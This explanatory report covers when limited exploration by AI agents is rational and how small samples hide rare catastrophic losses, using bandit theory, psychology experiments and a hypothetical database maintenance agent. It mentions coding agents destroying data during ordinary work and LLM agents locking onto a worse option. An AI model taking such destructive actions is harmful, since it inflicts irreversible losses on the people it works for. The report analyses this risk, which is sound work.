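# When limited exploration is rational for AI agents and when it conceals rare catastrophic outcomes

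## The choice facing an agent that has tried little

In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions and may learn from their results. Examples include a robot finding its way across a room and a language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually by issuing commands to software tools. Reinforcement learning studies how agents learn from the results of their own actions, without a set of correct answers to copy. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) describes a cycle in which the agent acts, receives a reward, and over many rounds arrives at a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The part of the situation that matters for what happens next is called the state.

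An agent with no outside information can learn what its actions do only by taking them. A trial is one use of an action whose outcome the agent observes, and a sample is a set of trials. Exploration means taking an action to learn what it does, while exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. These two aims conflict. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor choosing between treatments. Each prescription is meant to help a patient and also provides evidence about the treatment, but the doctor never sees how the same patient would have done on the alternative.

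The simplest form of this conflict is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), put the agent in a room with several such machines and a fixed number of pulls. The problem has a single state because the agent faces the same machines after every pull.

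Much of the theory of bandits assumes that payoffs stay within a fixed range. In their basic version of the problem, Foster and Rakhlin take every payoff to lie between 0 and 1, so no single outcome can wipe out the gains from a long run of good ones. But an agent that can delete a company's records can cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that nobody can undo or whose loss outweighs the gains from very many ordinary trials.

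Catastrophes are often also rare events, meaning outcomes so improbable that a sample of a given size will probably not contain them. An outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance is therefore rare in a sample of 20 trials but not in one of 100,000. For an output that a language model produces once in 100,000 responses, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number of responses needed for a reliable estimate of its probability at around a million.

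### A maintenance agent with two procedures

Suppose that a language-model agent maintains a company's databases and has two ways of doing each job. The slow procedure is worth 1.0 per job, every time. The fast procedure is worth 1.2, but once in 1,000 jobs, on average and without warning, it destroys data at a loss of L. The unit is the value of one slow job, so L = 50 means that an accident costs as much as 50 slow jobs bring in. The average value of the fast procedure is then

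1.2 − L/1,000

and the two procedures break even at L = 200.

| Loss L | Average value of the fast procedure | Better procedure | Chance of no loss in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.15 | fast, by 0.15 | 98% |
| 200 | 1.0 | neither | 98% |
| 2,000 | −0.8 | slow, by 1.8 | 98% |

The last column is 0.999^20, or 0.98, in every row because the chance of an accident is the same. A sample without an accident looks the same whatever L is. The agent sees twenty payoffs of 1.2, compares them with the 1.0 it gets from the slow procedure, and switches to the fast one. Over the next 1,000 jobs, the company can expect to be 150 better off from the switch if L is 50, but 1,800 worse off if L is 2,000.

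The observed average is also misleading in the remaining 2% of cases. When L is 50, a single accident in the 20 trials lowers the average to −1.3, and an agent that trusts it will drop the better procedure. When L is 2,000, one accident lowers the average to −98.8. The agent then chooses correctly, but its estimate is further from the true value of −0.8 than the 1.2 it would have observed without an accident. With a loss that large, no sample of 20 can produce an average close to the true value.

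The numbers in the example are invented, but accidents of this kind do happen. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 185 research papers and on 547 confirmed failures of coding agents, collected from the public fault reports of software projects on GitHub. The most consequential failures happened during ordinary, goal-directed work, not through deliberate misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety document for one of the company's coding models, lists data-destructive actions as a separate risk and describes training meant to prevent them. Neither source gives a rate for the example. Fault reports record accidents but not the jobs that went well, so they cannot show whether an agent destroys data in 1 job in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

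### Choosing well and estimating well

A decision-maker may use a sample to pick the better option or to learn how good, or how dangerous, an option is. Picking requires only the order of the options, which usually takes far fewer samples to learn.

Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, use rates to describe the difference between selecting the best option and estimating its value. If an agent tries each option n times and selects the one with the highest observed average, its chance of selecting the wrong option falls exponentially with n, provided the payoffs are light-tailed. Light-tailed roughly means that the probability of an outcome drops very fast as the outcome becomes more extreme. The error in the estimated average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many trials therefore halve the estimation error but reduce a 10% chance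 of a wrong selection to roughly 0.01%. Selection improves faster because poor estimates can still put the options in the right order if the errors are small compared with the gap between the options.

Simple regret, a common measure for bandit methods, is the difference between the average payoff of the best option and that of the option the agent finally selects. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls it unverifiable because a method can score well without establishing how good its selection is. Similarly, small samples of a gamble often point people to the better option while giving them an inaccurate picture of the gamble's rare outcomes, as Hertwig (2011) explains in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*.

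This reasoning can fail for the maintenance agent. A clean record, meaning a series of trials with no observed failure, makes the fast procedure look better by 0.2 but overstates its value by L/1,000, where L is the size of the rare loss. The fast procedure is therefore the better choice only if L is below 200. Twenty clean trials give no information about L, so the agent can ignore the size of the loss only if somebody already knows that it is below 200.

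Glynn and Juneja prove a general version of this. They consider procedures that select the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, for some δ below one half, whatever the options are. If payoffs have no upper limit and the class of possible options is rich enough, any such procedure needs an infinite number of trials on average, even when the options' averages are known to be well apart. The proof relies on the fact that for any option of this kind there is another that is almost indistinguishable from it in trials but has an arbitrarily high average, because it has a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The same reasoning applies to losses, with the sign reversed. If the fast procedure destroyed data once in 1,000,000 jobs at a loss of 2,000,000, its average would still be −0.8, but the chance of a clean record after 20 trials would rise from 98% to 99.998%.

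The paper also shows that, given known limits on how heavy the extremes can be, some methods meet the guarantee with a number of trials proportional to log(1/δ), which grows slowly as δ shrinks. For the maintenance agent, a limit on L would have to come from outside the trial record, such as from knowing which databases the agent has permission to alter or whether the company keeps backups.

### Trials that only inform and trials that count

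The company could let the agent practise on a copy of the database, where destroying data wastes only some computing time, or learn on the live system, where each trial is also a real job. The mathematics of exploration differs between the two cases.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with cosmetics and medical trials. A cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream before selling any of them. Only the quality of the formula it brings to market matters, so simple regret is the appropriate measure. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the patients are already ill, so a wrong treatment harms them during the trial. The appropriate measure there is cumulative regret, which adds up, over every test, the shortfall between the best option's average payoff and that of the option used.

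In the maintenance example with L = 2,000, twenty trials of the fast procedure on the live system carry a cumulative regret of 20 × 1.8 = 36. In 98% of cases, the company will still record a gain of 4 over the slow procedure. The same twenty trials on the copy cost almost nothing. They have the same 98% chance of finishing without an accident if the copy reproduces whatever causes it, and are certain to finish without one if it does not.

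Bubeck and colleagues show that, in the long run, no single way of exploring is best both for keeping cumulative regret low and for making a good final recommendation. An agent that keeps its cumulative regret low has to stop using options that look inferior, and the best methods try each of them only about log n times in n rounds. The agent therefore has little evidence about those options, and the expected shortfall of its final recommendation shrinks slowly, at best like a power of 1/n. If the agent divides its trials evenly, it incurs far more regret during the trials, but the expected shortfall falls exponentially with n. These results apply when n is large. For small and moderate numbers of trials, Bubeck and colleagues find that methods built to keep cumulative regret low can also give the better recommendation, which matters to anyone who can run only 20 trials rather than 20,000.

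Recent work still separates exploration from deployment. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) assumes an exploration phase in which mistakes carry no penalty, on the ground that fixed experimental periods are common in practice. Psychologists make the same distinction. In *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, Hertwig and Erev (2009) describe experiments in which people press two buttons as often as they like for free before making one draw for real money, and others in which every press pays out. In a variant of the second kind, people also see what the other button would have paid. Exploring and exploiting don't conflict in that variant, because people learn about both options whichever button they press.

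Language-model agents that learn while doing a task tend to explore very little unless something makes them. In each of 30 runs in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two other agents, one better than the other. A standard bandit algorithm, which favours options it has tried less, mostly chose the better partner but still tried the other occasionally. The language-model agents settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that partner was the worse one.

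### Two lines of research and an order of questions

Two research traditions bear on the problem. The psychology of decisions from experience took its modern form in 2004 with *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues. It studies how people choose when they must learn the odds from their own trials instead of reading them, and it addresses when a few trials are enough. The other tradition is reinforcement learning with safety limits and rare events. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define their field as learning policies with high average returns where reasonable performance or safety constraints also matter, during learning, after it, or both. Safe exploration is the part that limits the harm done while learning. They stress that a high average return does not rule out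 rare large losses, and repeat an example from the researcher Matthias Heger in which two policies have average returns of 311 and 310 (leaving aside a small term common to both). The policy with the higher average can return as little as 44, while the other never returns less than 310.

Anyone who decides how much the maintenance agent explores, or signs off on its test results, needs both literatures. The questions arise in roughly this order. Before any trials, could one more trial improve the choice enough to be worth running? Is a small sample good enough for this choice, or even better than a large one? Once the agent is at work, will its own choices let it discover its mistakes or keep it from doing so? If no failures have been recorded, how high could the failure rate still be? Where failures are too rare for ordinary testing, can their probability be estimated another way? How can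 the agent keep exploring without reaching dangerous states, and how can it learn from disasters it almost never encounters? If a single mistake could not be undone, should the agent try the fast procedure at all?

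## Working out how many trials are worth their cost

An agent should keep sampling as long as one more trial is expected to improve its later decisions by more than the trial costs. Skufca and ben-Avraham's *Sampling with Costs* applies this rule to a committee deciding how many job candidates to interview. Suppose the candidates' worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each interview costs 0.01. The best of n candidates has an expected worth of n/(n + 1). The ninth interview therefore adds 1/90, or about 0.011, but the tenth would add only 1/110, or about 0.009, so the committee should stop after nine.

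For an agent that chooses repeatedly among the same few actions, the condition for running another trial is

later decisions × (expected value of the best choice after the trial − value of the best choice now) > cost of the trial

The value of the best choice now is the average payoff the agent expects from the option it would pick if it stopped. To get the expected value after the trial, the agent works out what it would pick after each possible result and the payoff it would then expect, then averages those payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result. If no possible result would change the pick, the two values are equal and the trial is worth nothing. The cost covers time, computing, money and, on a live system, any harm the trial is expected to do.

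The calculation needs a probability for each result before the trial takes place. Those probabilities depend on a prior, which is what the agent or its operator believes about the options before seeing the evidence.

Suppose that L = 2,000 for the maintenance agent, and that the company's engineers think there is a 5% chance that the fast procedure has the flaw that destroys data once in 1,000 jobs, and that it otherwise has no flaw. They then expect the fast procedure to be worth 1.2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.1 per job and would choose it over the slow one. If they first test it on a copy of the database where the flaw would also appear, the test has a 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 chance of producing an accident. An accident would prove that the flaw exists, and the company would switch to the slow procedure, saving 1.8 per job. With 1,000 jobs to come, the first test is worth 0.00005 × 1,800 = 0.09, so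 the engineers should run it if it costs 0.01. Each clean test makes the flaw slightly less likely and the next test less valuable. After about 2,240 clean tests, the engineers should stop because another test would be worth less than it costs.

Twenty tests is the right number only under a narrow range of assumptions. If the engineers had started with a suspicion of 0.5%, or if only 100 jobs remained, the first test would be worth 0.009 and they should run none.

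Language-model agents often lack a usable prior. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies agents that must decide when to stop gathering information and commit to an answer. In one task, a model can answer a question at once or look up documents first, but a lookup multiplies its eventual reward by a factor γ below 1. The lookup is worthwhile if γ times the chance of being right afterwards is at least the chance of being right without it. With γ = 0.9 and an 80% chance of success after a lookup, the model should answer directly only if it is more than 72% sure. But the models' stated confidence was a poor guide, with an average gap of 0.618 between confidence and accuracy. Correcting the stated confidence against past results reduced the gap to 0.029. Models given the corrected estimates made better decisions about when to stop, and reinforcement learning alone did not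 teach them to do as well.

### Deciding from one or a few draws

The best-known argument for stopping very early comes from a psychology paper, *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), on how long people should think before they act. Vul and colleagues model a decision-maker who imagines possible states of the world in proportion to their probability, then takes the action that does best across the states imagined. They call each imagined state a "sample", but this report uses "draw" to avoid confusion with trials.

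In the simplest case there are two actions, one right and one wrong, and the decision-maker's beliefs favour one of them with probability p. After an odd number of draws k, the decision-maker takes the action that the majority of draws support. The chance that the majority supports the favoured action is

q = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of k. The favoured action is itself right only with probability p, so the chance of a correct decision is

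qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Vul and colleagues compare this to predicting the next toss of a bent coin after a few practice tosses. If the coin is nearly fair, practice hardly helps, and if it nearly always lands on heads, one toss provides almost all the useful information. Further tosses help most in between, when the probability of heads is around 0.7. Averaged over all probabilities, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first toss.

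Draws use up only time in the model, which Vul and colleagues measure as the time an action takes divided by the time a draw takes. At a ratio of 1, with actions and draws taking one second each, somebody with 100 seconds can make 100 blind guesses and expect 50 to be right. One draw before each action leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would give 50 right choices. When a right choice gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a single draw is best for all ratios below 10. When a wrong choice loses nothing, drawing is worthwhile only once the ratio reaches 2. These results treat every value of p as equally likely. They change little if the decision-maker can stop as soon as the draws agree strongly enough, and one draw remains best over a wide range of ratios with as many as 32 options. Vul and colleagues consider ratios near 10 realistic for laboratory tasks, though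 they call this speculation.

The draws come from the decision-maker's own beliefs, so they can't reveal something nobody expected, as a trial can. If an agent gives data loss a probability of zero, it can make 10,000 draws and none will include a lost database. Similarly, a language-model agent that drafts five plans and adopts the most common one learns nothing new about the database. Vul and colleagues also distinguish thinking from gathering data, but they expect similar trade-offs in both because the mathematics is closely related. That expectation is reasonable for the time spent, but it doesn't extend to unknown dangers.

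### What a costlier mistake changes

A numerical example makes the model's assumptions easier to judge. Let p = 0.9, and let an action take one unit of time and a draw a tenth of a unit, so a decision with k draws takes 1 + k/10 units. The last three columns show the average return per unit of time when a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 0, 1 or 4.

| Draws | Correct decisions | Wrong choice costs 0 | Wrong choice costs 1 | Wrong choice costs 4 |
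|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.000 | −1.500 |
| 1 | 82.0% | **0.745** | **0.582** | 0.091 |
| 3 | 87.8% | 0.675 | 0.581 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 89.3% | 0.595 | 0.524 | **0.311** |
| 7 | 89.8% | 0.528 | 0.468 | 0.288 |

When mistakes carry no penalty, one draw gives the best return, about 0.75. When a mistake carries a penalty of 4, five draws are best, and an agent that stopped after one would earn less than a third as much.

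The loss from a mistake matters more than the time a draw takes. If mistakes lose nothing, three draws beat one only when draws are almost three times as fast. At the original speed, three draws beat one as soon as a mistake loses slightly more than a right choice gains. Five draws become best at a loss of about 3.5, and seven at about 6. At a loss of 9, even unlimited instant draws would leave the agent with an average return of zero, because it would still be wrong one time in ten. Above that, it should not act at all if it has the option. Vul and colleagues leave such cases out of their main analysis. They note that with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, even an ideal decision-maker should stall whenever p is below two thirds.

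People seem to think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur, and used the choices to estimate how many draws each decision reflected. The estimate rose with the amount of money a better strategy would have earned (correlation 0.61).

For the maintenance agent with L = 2,000, however, a modest increase in the number of draws is not enough. If its beliefs are exactly right, one imagined job in 1,000 ends in data loss. The fast procedure is better in the other 999, so a majority vote will almost certainly favour it. More draws only make this wrong choice more certain, because the vote depends on how often each option wins, regardless of the margin.

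The agent does better if it averages the imagined payoffs, as the general form of the model requires. It then picks the fast procedure unless one of its k draws contains an accident. For k below 10,000, its expected payoff per job is 1 − 1.8 × 0.999^k, which is −0.79 with five draws. Choosing a procedure by tossing a coin would give 0.1, and the agent needs 693 draws to match that, before any deduction for time. Always using the slow procedure gives 1.0.

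Vul and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and illustrate it with Russian roulette, where a player who imagines only a few spins of the revolver may never imagine the loaded chamber. They suggest that a decision-maker could imagine high-stakes states more often than their probability warrants. This helps only if the decision-maker's beliefs already include the danger and someone knows which states are high-stakes.

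### Evidence that goes out of date

A second reason to rely on few observations is that conditions can change. If the company migrates its databases, trials from before the migration may no longer show what either procedure does, so they are worth less, however easy they were to run. Collecting a large sample may also take longer than the conditions last.

Some systems therefore gradually discount old evidence. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that sends each user request to one of several language models and learns from the quality of the answers. Companies change these models without notice, so the router multiplies the weight of its past evidence by 0.997 at every step. An observation keeps about 37% of its weight after 333 steps and 5% after 1,000.

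Any fixed rate of forgetting is a compromise. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) analyses a standard bandit algorithm that uses only a fixed window of recent observations. A short window discards useful evidence, while a long one retains misleading evidence from before a change. Even if the environment changes at most once, no window length makes losses grow as slowly as possible over time.

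People face the same compromise. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who adapted faster relied more on recent outcomes, according to models fitted to their choices. Those who gave older experience more weight stayed longer with a safe option.

Older observations are sometimes more useful to keep than recent ones. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, 2015) compared two ways of using a few past cases. In a wide range of changing environments, relying on cases that followed the same sequence of outcomes as the present one worked better than relying on the latest cases. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) illustrates this with a thought experiment. One button always pays 0. The other has paid −1, −1, −1, +2 in a repeating pattern for 15 rounds, so its last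 three payoffs were −1. Its average payoff is −0.4, yet most people would press it next because each earlier run of three losses was followed by a gain of 2. Those three cases are a better guide to the next payoff than the average of all 15 rounds.

The same habit weakens the influence of rare disasters. Erev and Marx describe a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 but loses 10 in one case out of ten, for an average of −0.1. They consider a person at round 64 who judges the gamble only by past rounds that followed the same three outcomes as the current one. If the last three rounds had no losses, the person has about 44 similar cases to go by, and the gamble looks profitable with probability 0.495. If one of the three brought a loss, the person has fewer than five similar cases on average, and the probability rises to about 0.6. A recent disaster can therefore make the gamble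 more attractive. Experiments show a matching pattern: people are most likely to take the gamble three rounds after a loss and least likely to take it 11 to 16 rounds after.

According to Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, most samples of size k will miss an event of probability p if k is below log(0.5)/log(1 − p). That means 13 or fewer trials for an event with a 5% chance, and 692 or fewer for the maintenance agent's 1-in-1,000 event. Erev suggests that people who neglect rare events in a stable setting are behaving as if the setting might change. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants gave rare outcomes too little weight, though less so when the outcomes were also extreme.

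An agent that remembered only its last 333 jobs would have no accident in its memory 72% of the time, even after years of using the fast procedure. If it had forgotten the danger, it could relearn it from its own experience only by having another accident. One remedy is to let the memory of ordinary payoffs fade but keep each accident on record until somebody establishes that its cause is gone.

### No sample size suits every difference

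The number of trials worth running also depends on the true difference between the options, which the trials are meant to reveal. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, November 2026) examines this problem. Methods for selecting the best of several options usually fix either an acceptable error rate or a budget of trials. Chick and colleagues instead add the cost of the trials to the expected loss from a wrong selection and minimise the total, an approach known as the economics of selection.

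In their simplest case, one option is worth exactly 0 and the other is worth an unknown amount θ. Each trial of the second option costs c and returns θ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. After n trials, the decision-maker picks the second option if its observed average is at least 0. The expected total cost is

cn + |θ| × Φ(−|θ|√n/σ)

The first term is the cost of the trials. The second is the probability of a wrong selection times the resulting loss, |θ|. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

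Chick and colleagues prove that, in general, no single n minimises this total for every θ. In their running example, a trial costs 1 and σ is 100,000. If the true difference is 500, the best number of trials is one, because the loss from a wrong selection is too small to justify more. If the difference is 10,000, the best number is about 450. At 50,000 it drops to about 50, because a difference that large takes fewer trials to detect.

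Since θ is unknown in advance, one way to choose the number of trials, n, is to minimize the total cost averaged over a prior. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 45,000, the best fixed sample is 207 trials. The other way is to choose the n whose highest possible total cost is lowest. For the same options and cost per trial, this gives 416 trials, about twice as many. Even with 416 trials, the decision-maker picks the wrong option 23% of the time in the worst case, where the options differ by about 3,700, because preventing more errors would cost more than it saved.

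Deciding after each trial whether to continue lowers the expected total cost compared with fixing the number of trials beforehand. Under the same prior, the best stopping rule uses 119 trials on average and cuts that cost from 419 to about 190.

That rule accounts for everything the agent might learn from further trials. A simpler rule, which stops when the estimated gain from the next trial alone falls to its cost, can stop too early. When Chick and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind, it did badly where the best option was also the noisiest. Looking one step ahead can also fail in Vul and colleagues' model, where the agent decides by majority vote among its draws. A second draw never improves accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. An agent that considers only the next draw therefore always stops at one, even where a mistake costs 4 and five draws are best.

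Rare losses cause another problem for the simpler rule, which estimates the noise from the payoffs seen so far. If twenty clean trials of the fast procedure all have a payoff of 1.2, the estimated noise is zero, so the estimated gain from another trial is also zero and the agent stops. Chick and colleagues show that, for the two-stage procedures they study, the worst-case criterion also needs a known upper limit on the noise, because the worst-case cost is otherwise infinite. For the maintenance agent, that again means a limit on L from outside the trial record.

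### When stopping early pays

Leaving aside the possibility that a small sample makes the better option easier to recognise, an agent has good reason to stop after a few trials under these conditions:

- A trial is expensive compared with what a better choice would gain over all the decisions that depend on it.
- A mistake costs about as much as a right choice earns, and the evidence for this comes from something other than the agent's own short record.
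- The options probably differ so little that the choice hardly matters, or so much that a few trials will show it.
- Conditions change quickly enough to make old trials misleading, and the agent or its operator keeps a separate record of known dangers.
- The agent can reverse its choice later at little cost.

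## Checking whether a small sample can beat a large one

One reason to stop after a few trials is that more trials take time and money. Some psychologists have argued that a small sample can lead to better choices than a large one even when extra trials take neither. If they are right, an operator could improve an agent's choices by showing it less evidence. Their argument starts from the fact that two options tend to look more different in a small sample than they really are.

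### Why a small sample makes a choice look easy

Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, call this the amplification effect. One of their examples is a choice between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 3.2 on average, so the true difference is 0.2. Suppose someone tries each option seven times. If the 32 never comes up, which happens 48% of the time, the sure option looks better by 3, or 15 times the true difference. If it comes up once, the gamble averages about 4.6 and looks better by about 1.6, which is the smallest difference that seven trials of each option can show.

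The general argument is short. Let Y be the observed difference between the two averages, with a positive sign when it favours the better option. The average of Y is the true difference. But a choice looks easy when the difference is large, whichever way it points, and a rearrangement of Hertwig and Pleskac's proof gives

average size of Y = true difference + 2 × P(Y < 0) × average size of Y when Y < 0

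The last term comes entirely from samples that favour the worse option, so there would be no amplification on average if such samples never occurred. In the example, the average size of the observed difference after seven trials is 3.07. The true difference contributes 0.2 of this, and the samples without a 32 contribute the other 2.87.

Hertwig and Pleskac measured the effect in 1,000 random pairs of gambles, each paying some amount between 0 and 100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The true difference within a pair averaged 15.2. The observed difference averaged 23.1 after two trials of each gamble and 17.2 after ten. Somebody who picked the gamble with the higher observed average would get the better one about 60% of the time after one trial of each, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Doubling the sample from ten to twenty added only two percentage points.

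Seven trials are therefore often good enough in this setting, but accuracy still rises with every increase in sample size. The 81% also depends on the kind of gamble. Few of the gambles had rare prizes, because the winning probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and none could produce a loss. For the maintenance agent with L = 2,000, amplification appears only in the average. After 20 trials of each procedure, the observed difference averages about 2.2 in absolute size, compared with a true difference of 1.8, but 98% of samples show a difference of 0.2 in favour of the wrong procedure.

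Hertwig and Pleskac conclude that small samples make choices easier, although not more accurate. They gave 265 students 12 choices between gambles. One group read the true probabilities, a second learned about the gambles by trying them as often as they liked, and a third read a summary of what a partner in the second group had seen. The median difficulty rating, from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult), was 3 for the true probabilities, 2 for the students' own trials and 1 for the summaries. Among students who ran their own trials, those who ran 12 or fewer found the choices easier than those who ran more.

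This ease can mislead. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that the typical difference between options was about twice as large in people's samples as in descriptions of the true odds. People chose the option with the higher observed average 66% of the time when their sample contained every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when it had missed one.

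### A fixed threshold that favours the small sample

The claim that small samples can improve choices needs a further assumption about how people decide. Fiedler and Kareev (2006), in *Does decision quality (always) increase with the size of information samples?*, assume that a decision-maker chooses between two options only if the difference between them in the sample exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise makes no choice.

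Suppose that an agent runs two search tools on the same queries, and that the better tool gives the better answer 60% of the time. The agent will adopt a tool only if that tool wins at least 80% of the comparisons. A hit is a decision to adopt the better tool, and a false alarm is a decision to adopt the worse one. After five comparisons, the chance of a hit is the chance that the better tool has won four or five:

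5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.337

Swapping 0.4 and 0.6 in the same sum gives the chance of a false alarm, 0.087. In the remaining 57.6% of cases, the agent adopts neither tool.

If the agent makes 20 comparisons and the threshold stays at 80%, a tool needs 16 wins. The better tool's observed share of wins still centres on 60%, but its standard deviation falls from 22 percentage points to 11. A result 20 points above the true value, which was common with five comparisons, is therefore unusual. The last row of the table uses a lower threshold, which matters for the objections to the model.

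| Comparisons | Wins needed | Hits | False alarms | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 (80%) | 33.7% | 8.7% | 57.6% |
| 20 | 16 (80%) | 5.1% | 0.03% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 13 (65%) | 41.6% | 2.1% | 56.3% |

With the 80% threshold, hits exceed false alarms by 25 percentage points after five comparisons and by only 5 after 20. With the larger sample, the agent almost never adopts either tool, including the wrong one. Fiedler and Kareev find this small-sample advantage across a broad range of simulated conditions and report experiments that support it. The advantage is clearest when the threshold is high compared with the true difference. But if the better tool won 90% of comparisons, well above the threshold, the agent would adopt it more often after 20 comparisons (96% of the time) than after five (92%).

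### Objections to the small-sample advantage

Cahan (2010), in *Decision Quality (Always) Increases With the Size of Information Samples*, argues that the small sample's advantage depends on a statistically invalid decision rule and a particular scoring method. In the example, if the two tools were equally good, one would still win at least four of five comparisons 37.5% of the time, but at least 16 of 20 only 1.2% of the time. An agent with a fixed 80% threshold therefore needs much stronger evidence to choose a tool after 20 comparisons than after five. If it needed only 13 wins out of 20, which one of two equal tools would reach 26% of the time, it would have more hits and fewer false alarms than with five comparisons.

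Cahan's other objection is that subtracting false alarms from hits assumes a wrong choice loses exactly as much as a right one gains. In the example, if a right choice gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, five comparisons return 0.337 − 0.087c on average, and 20 comparisons with the 80% threshold return 0.051 − 0.0003c. The small sample does better until c reaches about 3.3. Once c exceeds 3.9, the agent with five comparisons would do better to adopt neither tool.

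Fiedler and Kareev (2011), in *Clarifying the Advantage of Small Samples*, reply that Cahan confuses how people should decide with how they do. They argue that people often give little weight to sample size, so a constant threshold is a realistic assumption. They predict that small samples have an advantage only for choices, not for estimates, and only when thresholds are high and constant. They also deny that ignoring unequal gains and losses seriously biases the comparison in favour of small samples. In the search-tool example, they are right when gains and losses are moderately unequal, but Cahan is right when the difference is large.

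Evans and Buehner (2011) raise another objection in *Small samples do not cause greater accuracy*. They suggest that clear early results lead people to stop sampling, so small samples and correct choices go together without one causing the other. Suppose an agent stops as soon as one tool is two wins ahead. If the better tool wins 90% of comparisons, the agent needs 2.4 comparisons on average and is right 99% of the time. If the better tool wins 55%, the agent needs about four and is right 60% of the time. The agent is more accurate with smaller samples because those choices are easier. Evans and Buehner add that the second of the 2006 experiments favoured large samples, and that a threshold that falls as the sample grows describes people's choices better than a fixed one. Kareev and Fiedler (2011), in *Judge for Yourself*, reject these criticisms.

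Much of this repeats an earlier argument about how people notice correlations. Kareev (2000), in *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations*, calculated that samples of about seven, roughly what short-term memory can hold, are the most likely to make a strong correlation look even stronger. A limited memory might therefore help people detect useful relationships early. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that small samples also suggest relationships that don't exist. By their analysis, a relationship that appears in a sample is always more likely to be real if the sample is large. The same is true in the search-tool example. With the 80% threshold, 79% of the agent's choices are correct after five comparisons and 99% after 20. Kareev (2005), in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold*, answered that the original analysis is sound once one weighs the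 gains and losses from every outcome, including missed relationships.

Anderson and Doherty (2003) had already tested this with a simulation in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*. They drew samples of five and of ten from populations in which the true correlation was either 0.56 or zero, and scored each sample size by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The samples of five did better when the threshold for declaring a correlation was 0.8 or 0.9, and the samples of ten did better when it was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

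The small sample's advantage is therefore real, but it comes from the decision rule. An agent with 20 results can always ignore 15 of them, so free extra evidence can do harm only if the agent or its operator uses it badly. The small sample does better when the threshold is fixed and lies above the true difference, when making no choice wastes an opportunity, and when the loss from a wrong choice is at most a few times the gain from a right one. A company might create these conditions by adopting a new tool only if it wins 80% of its tests, however many tests the company runs. Lowering the threshold as results accumulate would work better than running fewer tests.

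None of this helps with rare catastrophes. A threshold on the share of wins, like a majority vote, doesn't account for the size of a loss, so the maintenance agent's fast procedure would pass almost any threshold, whether after five comparisons or 500.

### When the less-tested option is the better bet

A small sample can also be attractive because it leaves more room for an option to be much better than it has looked so far. In *Choosing the Devil You Don't Know* (Kutzner, Read and colleagues, 2017), 73 students chose between wheels with unknown proportions of blue and red. They won money if their wheel came up blue at least 50 times in the next 100 spins. In one task, both wheels had come up blue a quarter of the time, but one had been spun 8 times and the other 36. The wheel with 8 spins had about a 10% chance of reaching the target, while the other had almost none. When both had come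 up blue three quarters of the time, the wheel with 36 spins was the better choice, because it was nearly certain to succeed while the one with 8 spins had a 10% chance of failing.

Most students chose correctly in both tasks, 63% in the first and 77% in the second. But when the observed proportions differed by about ten percentage points, they favoured the wheel with the higher proportion regardless of sample size. This partly supports Fiedler and Kareev's view that people neglect sample size. The wheels also show why the purpose of the choice matters. Somebody who needs an outstanding result may reasonably choose the option with the shorter record, but a company that mainly wants to avoid losing its data should choose the one with the longer record if the two records look equally good.

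### What people miss when they learn from a few trials

The drawback of a small sample is clearest in experiments on rare outcomes. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half learned about them by pressing buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for money. The second group pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times across both options. The table shows the share of students in each group who preferred the gamble to the sure amount.

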